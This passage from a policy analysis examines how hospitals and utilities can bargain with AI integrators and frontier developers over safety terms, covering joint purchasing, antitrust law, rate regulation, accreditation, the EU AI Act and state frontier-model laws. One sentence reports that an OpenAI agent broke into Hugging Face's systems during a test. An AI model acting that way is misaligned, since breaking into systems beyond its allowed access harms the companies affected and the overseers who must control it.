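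A well-known buyer can also bargain by letting the developer publicise the deal. If the hospital system spending $30 million helped persuade ten others to spend the same amount, the developer would gain $300 million in sales. The buyer could withhold permission for a press release until the developer accepted its terms. This works best for early customers, since a developer that already has several famous hospitals as customers needs the next one less.

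### Integrators have more choice than their customers

The hypothetical utility provides 5% of its integrator's revenue, so losing the utility as a customer would hurt the integrator. If half of the integrator's 20 customers asked for the same automatic check on switching orders, it would almost certainly build the check, because refusing would put $20 million of its $40 million in revenue at risk.

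The same integrator pays the developer $4 million a year, which is 20 times the utility's share but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The integrator's main advantage is being able to change models for all of its customers at once. If the change cost $1 million in new instructions and tests, the savings from a rival developer charging 25% less would cover that within a year.

Integrators do switch model suppliers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Spellbook was responding to a new competitor, so the case doesn't show that an integrator would switch to get better safety terms for a hospital. There is also no sign that losing the business led Anthropic to change Claude.

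Buyers can make such a switch more likely by judging integrators on the terms they get from developers. A hospital might score a bidder higher if its developer has promised to support each version for 12 months. The integrator could then win a $2 million contract by choosing a more accommodating developer, which is a stronger incentive to switch than the hospital's indirect $200,000.

### OpenAI's approach to the power companies

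OpenAI sought out utilities in 2026, although they are small customers. In July it invited security chiefs from a dozen major utilities to its headquarters. In early September it met a larger group that included Dominion Energy and Southern California Edison. A week later its chief executive, Sam Altman, met executives at EEI's annual meeting in Colorado, whose attendees included Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra. Mak (2026) describes all three meetings in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, a report for Politico.

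Altman was offering help through Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, which gives approved organisations AI models for finding and fixing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which OpenAI aims to use up within six months. The priorities include water and electricity companies, local governments and small banks. If OpenAI values the access at its normal prices, the programme will cost it less than $1 billion.

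OpenAI had several reasons to be generous. It had faced more scrutiny since one of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). It also needs electricity. In March, *How Big Tech and Big Power are locking arms* (Plautz, Tamborrino and colleagues, 2026) summed up technology companies' message to the energy industry as "We need more electricity, and we need it now." In November, OpenAI announced in *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* that it would work with utilities so that its future data centres could use less power when the grid is under strain.

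Utilities can't easily trade electricity for better software terms. They generally have to treat similar customers alike, so a utility that connected OpenAI's data centre sooner because OpenAI had accepted a warranty would probably break the rules. But a developer that depends on utilities' goodwill may listen more carefully to their requests.

The utilities needed OpenAI too, because they expect more attacks that use AI and many lack the staff to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that access to models doesn't solve the shortage of people who understand both cybersecurity and physical equipment. A utility without such people will find it harder to check Daybreak's advice or replace the product when the subsidy ends.

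Subsidised access also weakens the usual contract remedies. If a utility receives $500,000 of access but pays only $50,000, and OpenAI's ordinary liability cap applies, OpenAI would normally owe at most $50,000 for a serious failure. The utility also has little payment to withhold. OpenAI knows these customers have limited budgets. Its head of global energy policy, John McCarrick, told Politico that utilities "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology" as big banks can.

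The meetings were still an unusual chance to negotiate. EEI had published its AI clauses only three months before its members met Altman, and the September group served more than half of the US population. Neither Mak's report nor OpenAI's announcement mentions any discussion of accuracy, updates or liability. The utilities could have asked for a named contact for incidents, notice of model changes and the results of tests on utility software, none of which would have been much of a burden on OpenAI.

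### Buying together

These buyers would still be small customers if they negotiated together. A hundred utilities like the invented one would pay a developer $20 million a year in total, or 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue. But a joint request could be easier to grant, because a developer might refuse to run 100 different tests for 100 utilities but agree to run one that all of them accept.

Common clauses are the simplest way to do this, and both industries already have them. They save legal fees and show vendors which requests to expect repeatedly. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers to consider what vendors can feasibly promise on accuracy and transparency, because unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. EEI's demand for a licence to "all Training Data" is unrealistic in this way.

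Hospitals can gain bargaining power through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate prices and terms for their members. Vizient and Premier are the largest, and Premier helped to write the model contract for medical devices. Members can usually buy elsewhere, so a contract with the group doesn't guarantee a vendor their business. A group that persuaded 200 hospitals to commit to its contract in advance would have much more bargaining power.

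These groups also have a conflict of interest, since vendors pay them fees, typically a percentage of sales and often up to 3%. A 3% fee on $10 million of AI purchases would be $300,000, which the group would lose if it dropped the vendor for refusing a safety clause. Neither Vizient nor Premier seems to have published a contract in which a frontier developer accepted terms on accuracy or version pinning.

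Small utilities have a promising alternative because many of them already own suppliers together. National Information Solutions Cooperative, for example, sells billing and mapping software to the rural electric cooperatives that own it. If such a company built a product on a developer's AI model, it would have a strong incentive to pass its customers' demands on to the developer. Cities that run their own utilities often buy electricity through joint agencies, which could also buy software.

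EPRI's consortium is better placed to test AI than to negotiate contracts for it. It includes energy companies such as Duke, Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric, and plans common benchmarks for the industry, according to NVIDIA. According to EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium*, it will also provide tools for testing AI before utilities use it and a way to feed results from early installations back into development. If the consortium's members all required a score on the same switching test, developers would have a reason to improve that score.

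The consortium's own models for the power industry could also give utilities an alternative to frontier models for some tasks. But Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to frontier models, sit on the consortium's advisory committee, so utilities would need to agree on their purchasing demands elsewhere.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law generally lets buyers purchase together unless doing so unreasonably restricts competition. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court recognised that purchasing cooperatives can make their members more efficient. Buyers who agree with each other on the price they will pay, without combining their purchases, are much more likely to be breaking the law.

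Under federal guidance from 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission normally wouldn't challenge joint purchasing by hospitals if the group accounted for less than 35% of sales of the product in its market and the joint purchases cost less than 20% of each competing member's revenue. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so hospitals can't rely on those limits, but the limits still give a rough idea of the antitrust risk.

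Hospitals and utilities account for far less than 35% of the market for frontier models. But nearly all customers for hospital note-taking software provide healthcare, so a group covering half the country's hospitals could pass 35% of that market. Joint buying therefore carries the most legal risk where it would be most powerful, in dealings with specialised integrators.

Buyers take a bigger risk if they agree that none of them will buy from a developer that rejects their clauses. A court could treat this as an illegal boycott even if the buyers had good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that public safety justified their ban on competitive bidding. Buyers are safer if they publish common requirements and each decides alone whether to insist on them, as Shell did with its deadline for control-system vendors. Buyers that compete with one another should also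 keep their bids and planned prices to themselves.

City-owned utilities have some extra protection from antitrust suits. A 1984 federal law prevents plaintiffs in these suits from collecting damages from local governments, although a court can still order the governments to stop the conduct at issue.

### Do small buyers benefit when large ones win?

No study seems to have tracked whether the concessions an AI vendor makes to one customer reach others. The cost of extending each concession gives some idea of how likely that is.

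| Concession to a large buyer | Cost of extending it to others | Likely benefit to a small buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to the shared model | Almost nothing after training | Automatic |
| Published rate of omissions in clinical notes | Almost nothing after the test | Full, if the developer publishes it |
| Longer support for an old version | Some extra computing | Probable, if customers share the same servers |
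| Lower price | Lost revenue from each customer | Only if the list price falls |
| Higher liability cap | More risk with each customer | Unlikely |
| Separate environment or extra staff | Roughly the same again for each customer | Unlikely |

Existing contracts fit this pattern fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI promise every business customer that they won't train on its data without permission, whereas OpenAI's exception to the liability cap for injury or death is in its government agreement but not in its May 2025 standard terms. Prices have changed in both ways, through lower list prices available to any customer and discounts available only to customers who negotiated them. EconoTimes reports that new model pricing and contractual discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

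A small hospital could ask for a most-favoured-customer clause, which would entitle it to any better terms the vendor gives to similar customers. It would struggle to enforce the clause if the other contracts were secret. Such clauses could also make vendors refuse more requests. A vendor might accept a higher liability cap for one utility, but not if every similar customer could then demand it.

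Small buyers would gain more from seeing the contracts that large ones have signed. Public hospitals and city-owned utilities often have to release their contracts on request, though they may black out trade secrets. A small hospital could then ask its integrator for the same terms. If the integrator already gives a large hospital system 30 days to test each update, giving the small hospital the same period may cost it very little. The small hospital would still need somebody to run the tests.

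## Does a contract work only when regulators stand behind it?

A contract can work without a regulator when the integrator controls what the buyer wants, such as error logs or an automatic check on switching orders. Regulators matter much more when a clause needs something from the developer, because hardly any utility or hospital is a big enough customer to insist on it. So far, US regulators have mostly asked utilities questions and offered hospitals voluntary guidance. The European Union has put more duties on developers, but it has postponed some of the rules that would help buyers most.

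### How a regulator can help a buyer

Suppose the invented utility wants a monthly error log for its switching-order assistant and the integrator refuses. A state regulator could require such a log whenever a utility uses AI to draft switching orders. The utility then couldn't drop the demand, and the integrator would know that. The regulator could also refuse to let the utility charge customers for an assistant bought without the log, so shareholders would pay the $2 million a year. Or the law could require integrators to give every customer a log, so the utility wouldn't have to negotiate for one.

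Rules imposed on buyers work only if the vendor wants to keep their business. The utilities in one state might matter a lot to the integrator but hardly matter to the developer. If the rule required something only the developer could supply, the utilities might lose the assistant.

The grid's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, avoids that danger by letting utilities comply without getting the terms they asked for, which also makes it weaker.

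### Who pays for a utility's AI?

An investor-owned utility in the US can't freely set its own prices. A state commission decides how much it may collect from customers, using roughly this formula:

$$R = E + D + T + r \times B$$

R is the yearly revenue the utility may collect. E is its operating expenses, D is depreciation, T is taxes, and B is the value of its plant and equipment after depreciation. The commission also sets r, the return that investors may earn on B. According to CalMatters (2025), investors typically pay for infrastructure first, and customers reimburse them once regulators approve the costs.

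If the commission rejects a cost, the utility can't include it in R and shareholders bear it. The main test is prudence, which NASUCA (2026), the association of state consumer advocates, defines as what a reasonable manager would have done with the information available at the time. NASUCA's checklist for prudence reviews also includes a cost-benefit analysis, serious consideration of alternatives and evidence of competitive bidding for major contracts. A separate test is whether completed equipment is "used and useful", meaning that it serves customers.

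The prudence test could give template clauses more force than they have on their own. If a bad switching order caused a $40 million accident, the commission could ask why the utility had bought the assistant without an acceptance test. The utility would have a weaker defence if its trade association had recommended suitable wording. But EEI's template leaves the design of any test to the utility. The commission might also still find a utility prudent if it could show that it had asked for a clause and been refused.

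Disallowances can be large. In January 2024 New Mexico's commission disallowed $84.8 million because the utility PNM had invested imprudently in the Four Corners coal plant. Opponents appealed, partly because they put the excess cost at $238.7 million. A $2 million software fee is much less likely to attract attention, since it would be 0.1% of revenue at a utility that collects $2 billion a year.

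Commissions do question spending on AI. According to E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient*, California's regulators are resisting the cost of the utility PG&E's monitoring programme, which includes 1,600 weather stations that use AI to forecast fire risk. That dispute is about how much customers should pay, and the article does not cover the vendors' contract terms.

A legislature can also exclude a whole category of costs from customers' rates in advance. Donaghy (2026), in *Utility Accountability Law Saved Nearly $13 Million Annually for PG&E Customers*, credits California's Ratepayer Protection Act with keeping nearly $13 million a year out of PG&E's rates. The figure comes from a group that campaigns on utility accountability. A state could likewise exclude the cost of AI products bought without specified safety terms.

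No US commission appears to have made its approval of AI spending depend on vendor terms. *Power Play* (Bland and Hooshidary, 2026), a survey of AI and energy law as of February 2026 for the National Conference of State Legislatures, mentions no state law that sets terms for utilities' AI purchases. The nearest examples concern cybersecurity. A 2023 Maryland law, for instance, requires the state's commission to set security standards for the companies it regulates.

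In March 2026 an Arizona commissioner opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI, including its use in buying equipment, and promised a workshop by the end of the year (Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026)). The announcement sets no conditions on vendors or costs.

How commissions treat software could influence which AI a utility buys. An industry commentary, EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), notes that utilities earn a return on capital investments but generally not on running costs such as subscriptions. Suppose the invented utility bought a $2 million system to run on its own computers, and shareholders financed half of it. At PG&E's 2026 rate of 9.98%, they would earn about $100,000 in the first year, compared with nothing on a $2 million subscription.

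Utilities have a reason to prefer systems they own, even if a subscription would serve customers better, though ownership makes it easier to pin a version. EEPower proposes that commissions let utilities treat installing AI as an investment whenever it serves as infrastructure, and treat retraining and monitoring as running costs.

State commissions also lack authority over some buyers. Most of the country's electric utilities belong to cities or to their customers, and in most states the utilities' own boards or city councils set their prices. A city council could also attach conditions to AI spending, but it would rarely have the technical staff that a commission has.

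### The New York inquiry

New York has gone further than Arizona in collecting information. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission launched what Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls an audit of electricity, gas and water utilities. The commission has ordered the utilities to report on themselves and doesn't seem to have published any findings or recommendations about their systems yet.

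The utilities must list all their uses of AI and disclose their policies and procedures for it, which the commission will judge against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission's concerns include invented answers, bias, poor transparency, cyberattacks and systems that can fail when conditions change. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early.

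The utilities must report twice a year and say whether each system uses older machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, so the commission should have received them by mid-November. National Grid, another large utility, said it would supply the inventory.

News accounts of the order don't mention vendors' contracts, so the commission may learn that a utility uses generative AI without learning whether the utility can reject an update. In the next round, it could ask which developer trained the model, how much notice the utility gets of changes, and whether anyone can reconstruct a past output. The answers would show which integrators already give some utilities better terms. They would also show whether many utilities depend on the same model, which no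 single utility can find out for itself.

### What hospital accreditation adds

The Joint Commission, a private non-profit, inspects and accredits most US hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, generally accepts this accreditation as proof that a hospital meets its conditions. Few hospitals could afford to lose Medicare's payments, so a requirement for accreditation has much of the force of law.

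In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product and what its known limits are, and to keep monitoring the product after installation.

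A hospital can ignore the guidance without losing accreditation, and the certification the two organisations planned was also voluntary. A vendor that won't say how often its product leaves out an allergy can therefore still sell to accredited hospitals. If the Joint Commission made vendor test results a condition of accreditation, integrators would face the same request from most US hospitals at once. Small hospitals might suffer, though, if integrators passed on the cost of the tests or served only large customers.

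The guidance may be more useful for sharing incident reports. It encourages hospitals to report AI safety events to independent bodies without identifying patients or the hospital. That would let hospitals pool reports of rare faults, provided their contracts don't forbid it.

### The disclosure rule for health records

A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, put a duty on the integrator. Companies such as Epic can get their records systems certified through a US health department programme. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid Medicare payment cuts, so a large vendor can hardly do without it.

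From 1 January 2025, a certified vendor had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it supplied as part of its system. These include the tool's intended use, its training data, its measured performance, and how often the vendor updates and checks it. The vendor also had to publish a summary of how it manages the tool's risks. Some generative AI that supports decisions about patients also counts as a predictive tool.

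The HTI-1 rule had gaps. The vendor could state that it had no information about some facts, including the results of outside validation. If another company developed the tool and the hospital installed it separately, the records vendor mainly had to provide a place for the information. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could disclose that its sepsis model did poorly in an outside test and still sell it.

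In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in its rules for health software. They remain binding until a final rule repeals them, so a hospital should check which version is in force. It would be safer for the contract to require the vendor to disclose the same 31 facts. The vendor has already had to collect this information for its existing tools, and a contractual duty to supply it would generally remain if the federal one were repealed.

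### What the EU requires of developers and integrators

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to its "provider", the company that puts it on the market under its own name. This will usually be the integrator. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices, as well as AI meant to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A safety component directly protects infrastructure or people but isn't needed for the system to function. The Act's introduction gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. AI used only for cybersecurity doesn't count.

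The switching-order assistant might not fall under the high-risk rules, since the integrator could argue that it only does paperwork. An AI program that checked each order for crews on the line would much more clearly fall under them. The Act could therefore regulate the safety check more strictly than the assistant whose mistakes it catches. Simple checks that follow rules written entirely by people generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

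Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies AI, tools or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This resembles a flow-down clause required by law, and its wording appears to cover frontier developers. The article doesn't set a price, an accuracy level or a liability cap, and a developer can avoid the duty by refusing to supply models for high-risk uses.

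Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models whether or not anyone uses the models in a high-risk system. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The documentation must cover, among other things, the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code in which developers agree to answer integrators' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

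Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, but left the developers' duty to inform integrators in place.

| Rule | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on a model | Developer | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before that date |
| European Commission's power to enforce developers' duties | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
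| High-risk rules for safety components in utilities, with written supplier agreements | Integrator and its suppliers | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Device maker or integrator | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

From the later dates, integrators must also tell buyers how accurate a high-risk system is and describe foreseeable risks. Systems already on the market will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, so buyers of older products will have to wait longer for this information or negotiate for it.

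The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, roughly 10,000 times the $200,000 that the invented utility's integrator could recover under the standard liability cap. An integrator can also complain to the EU's AI Office about a developer without suing.

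Article 53 entitles companies that build on the model to its documentation, but gives a hospital no direct right to it. The hospital can ask its integrator to pass on whatever isn't confidential. American buyers can ask for the same documents, since a developer that has already prepared them for Europe could share them at almost no extra cost. However, Article 53 doesn't require a developer to measure how often its model omits allergies or reverses switching steps.

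### Are the EU's model clauses worth using?

The European Commission has supported model clauses that public bodies can use to buy AI. The February 2025 version has a full form for high-risk systems and a light form for others. According to Oregon State Bar's comparison of the two, the clauses are voluntary and were meant to bridge the period until the AI Act applies in full. The postponement has lengthened that period.

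The two forms have mostly the same terms. Both require the supplier to identify and reduce risks throughout the contract, keep automatic logs, provide technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. The high-risk form adds an assessment before delivery and lets the buyer audit the supplier at any time during the contract. It also has an optional clause requiring the supplier to hand over the information needed to manage the system's risks if the buyer will keep using it after the contract ends.

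This is a good starting point for a public hospital or city-owned utility in Europe. The high-risk form requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is more than most AI contracts offer. But the buyer and supplier have to fill in the annex on accuracy measures themselves. If they leave it vague, the buyer will get little more than a promise of an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The parties should also agree on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a substantial modification, because the integrator and the hospital could easily disagree.

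The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract. Used alone, they would give the invented utility a lot of information about its assistant but wouldn't make anyone pay for a burnt-out transformer. Some clauses also require things an integrator can't supply. One optional provision covers the system's source code and data sets, which a frontier developer is no more likely to hand over than the training data covered by EEI's template.

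The Oregon State Bar's article calls the clauses "battle-tested" and says they are rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private companies. To support this, it mostly cites law firms that suggest private buyers might find the clauses useful. It doesn't count signed contracts or give an example of a supplier that changed its product because of the clauses.

### State laws for frontier developers

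California and New York have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers, whether or not customers ask for those duties. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Broadly the same |
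| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Similar documents |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces the law | State attorney general | State attorney general |

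Unlike the standard contracts, California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can penalise those that don't. The law also bars these developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. But the highest penalty is only $1 million, which Anthropic earns in under eight minutes.

Neither law would do much about the ordinary failures that worry utilities and hospitals. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The $40 million cost of the switching accident is 4% of that sum. A model that regularly leaves allergies out of notes could hurt more than 50 patients over several years without any single incident coming close to either threshold.

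Developers send their incident reports to the state, not to customers, and California will publish only anonymous summaries. A hospital could ask its integrator for a clause that requires a warning whenever the developer reports an incident involving the model the hospital uses. The developer would already have investigated by then, so the warning would take little extra work, although it might want to keep some details secret while it fixes the problem.

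The state laws may not last in their present form. Bland and Hooshidary describe a federal executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and called on Congress to override them with a national framework. A condition on what a utility may charge its customers would probably be easier to defend, because states have regulated utility prices for more than a century.

### The auditors promised to the White House

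In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

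These audits could save buyers a lot of work. A small hospital can't inspect a frontier developer, but it could read a summary by somebody who has. The summary would be useful if it described how the developer tests updates, investigates faults and decides when to withdraw a model. But like the certificates for control-system vendors, it might show only that the developer has good procedures, not that its model works. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, who may be reluctant to upset a client.

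The accord is voluntary, but a customer can make part of it binding by contract. The hospital system that spends $30 million a year with a developer could ask for a warranty that the developer has an outside auditor, and for a copy of the auditor's conclusions. The developer has already promised publicly to have an auditor, so refusing the warranty would be awkward. It would have more reason to resist sharing the conclusions, especially if they were bad.

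### Which should come first, law or contract?

The best argument for law is that it protects buyers who can't negotiate. A rural hospital gets the same rights as a large one, and a developer can't avoid the rule by turning down one customer. Law also reaches companies that never sign a contract with the buyer, which solves the main supply-chain problem. Medical devices provide a supporting precedent, since the available evidence suggests that little changed for ordinary device makers until section 524B let the FDA block sales on security grounds.

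Contracts are quicker to write and change than regulations. EEPower's commentary warns that AI capabilities change within months while rules take years to write, so a rule built around today's technology may soon be useless. The EU postponed its high-risk rules for utilities by 16 months. A utility that starts negotiating this week could have a clause on error logs by spring and revise it at renewal, without waiting for a legislature.

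A contract is faster than a law only if the vendor agrees to it, and a developer may refuse for years. The comparison is also unfair to legislators in that they must write rules that suit thousands of companies, while a contract has to suit only two parties.

A stronger argument for contracts is that they can be specific. A utility's engineers need only an afternoon to define a serious error in a switching order, but a legislature is unlikely to try and would probably do it badly. The utility can also enforce the contract itself, without relying on a state attorney general who has many other cases and may never take an interest in one utility's assistant.

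Buyers shouldn't wait for a regulator before negotiating terms that depend only on the integrator. A utility can already get logs, retesting and a right to stop using the product, so a law would mainly help buyers who forgot to ask or whose only supplier refuses. Version support, tests of the underlying model and reports of faults found elsewhere also depend on the developer. Buyers have asked for some of these in template clauses, but a developer can lose almost nothing by refusing. A legal minimum would change that, and each contract could then add the details that matter to a particular control room or ward.

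EEPower's proposal for the grid would require human authority over any action that changes the grid's state, and a complete, tamper-proof record of what the AI did. A commission could put both requirements in a two-sentence rule that wouldn't need rewriting for each new model, and leave the details to the contract. The contract would name the engineers who may approve an order, list what each log entry must contain and set a deadline for the integrator to produce the record after an accident.
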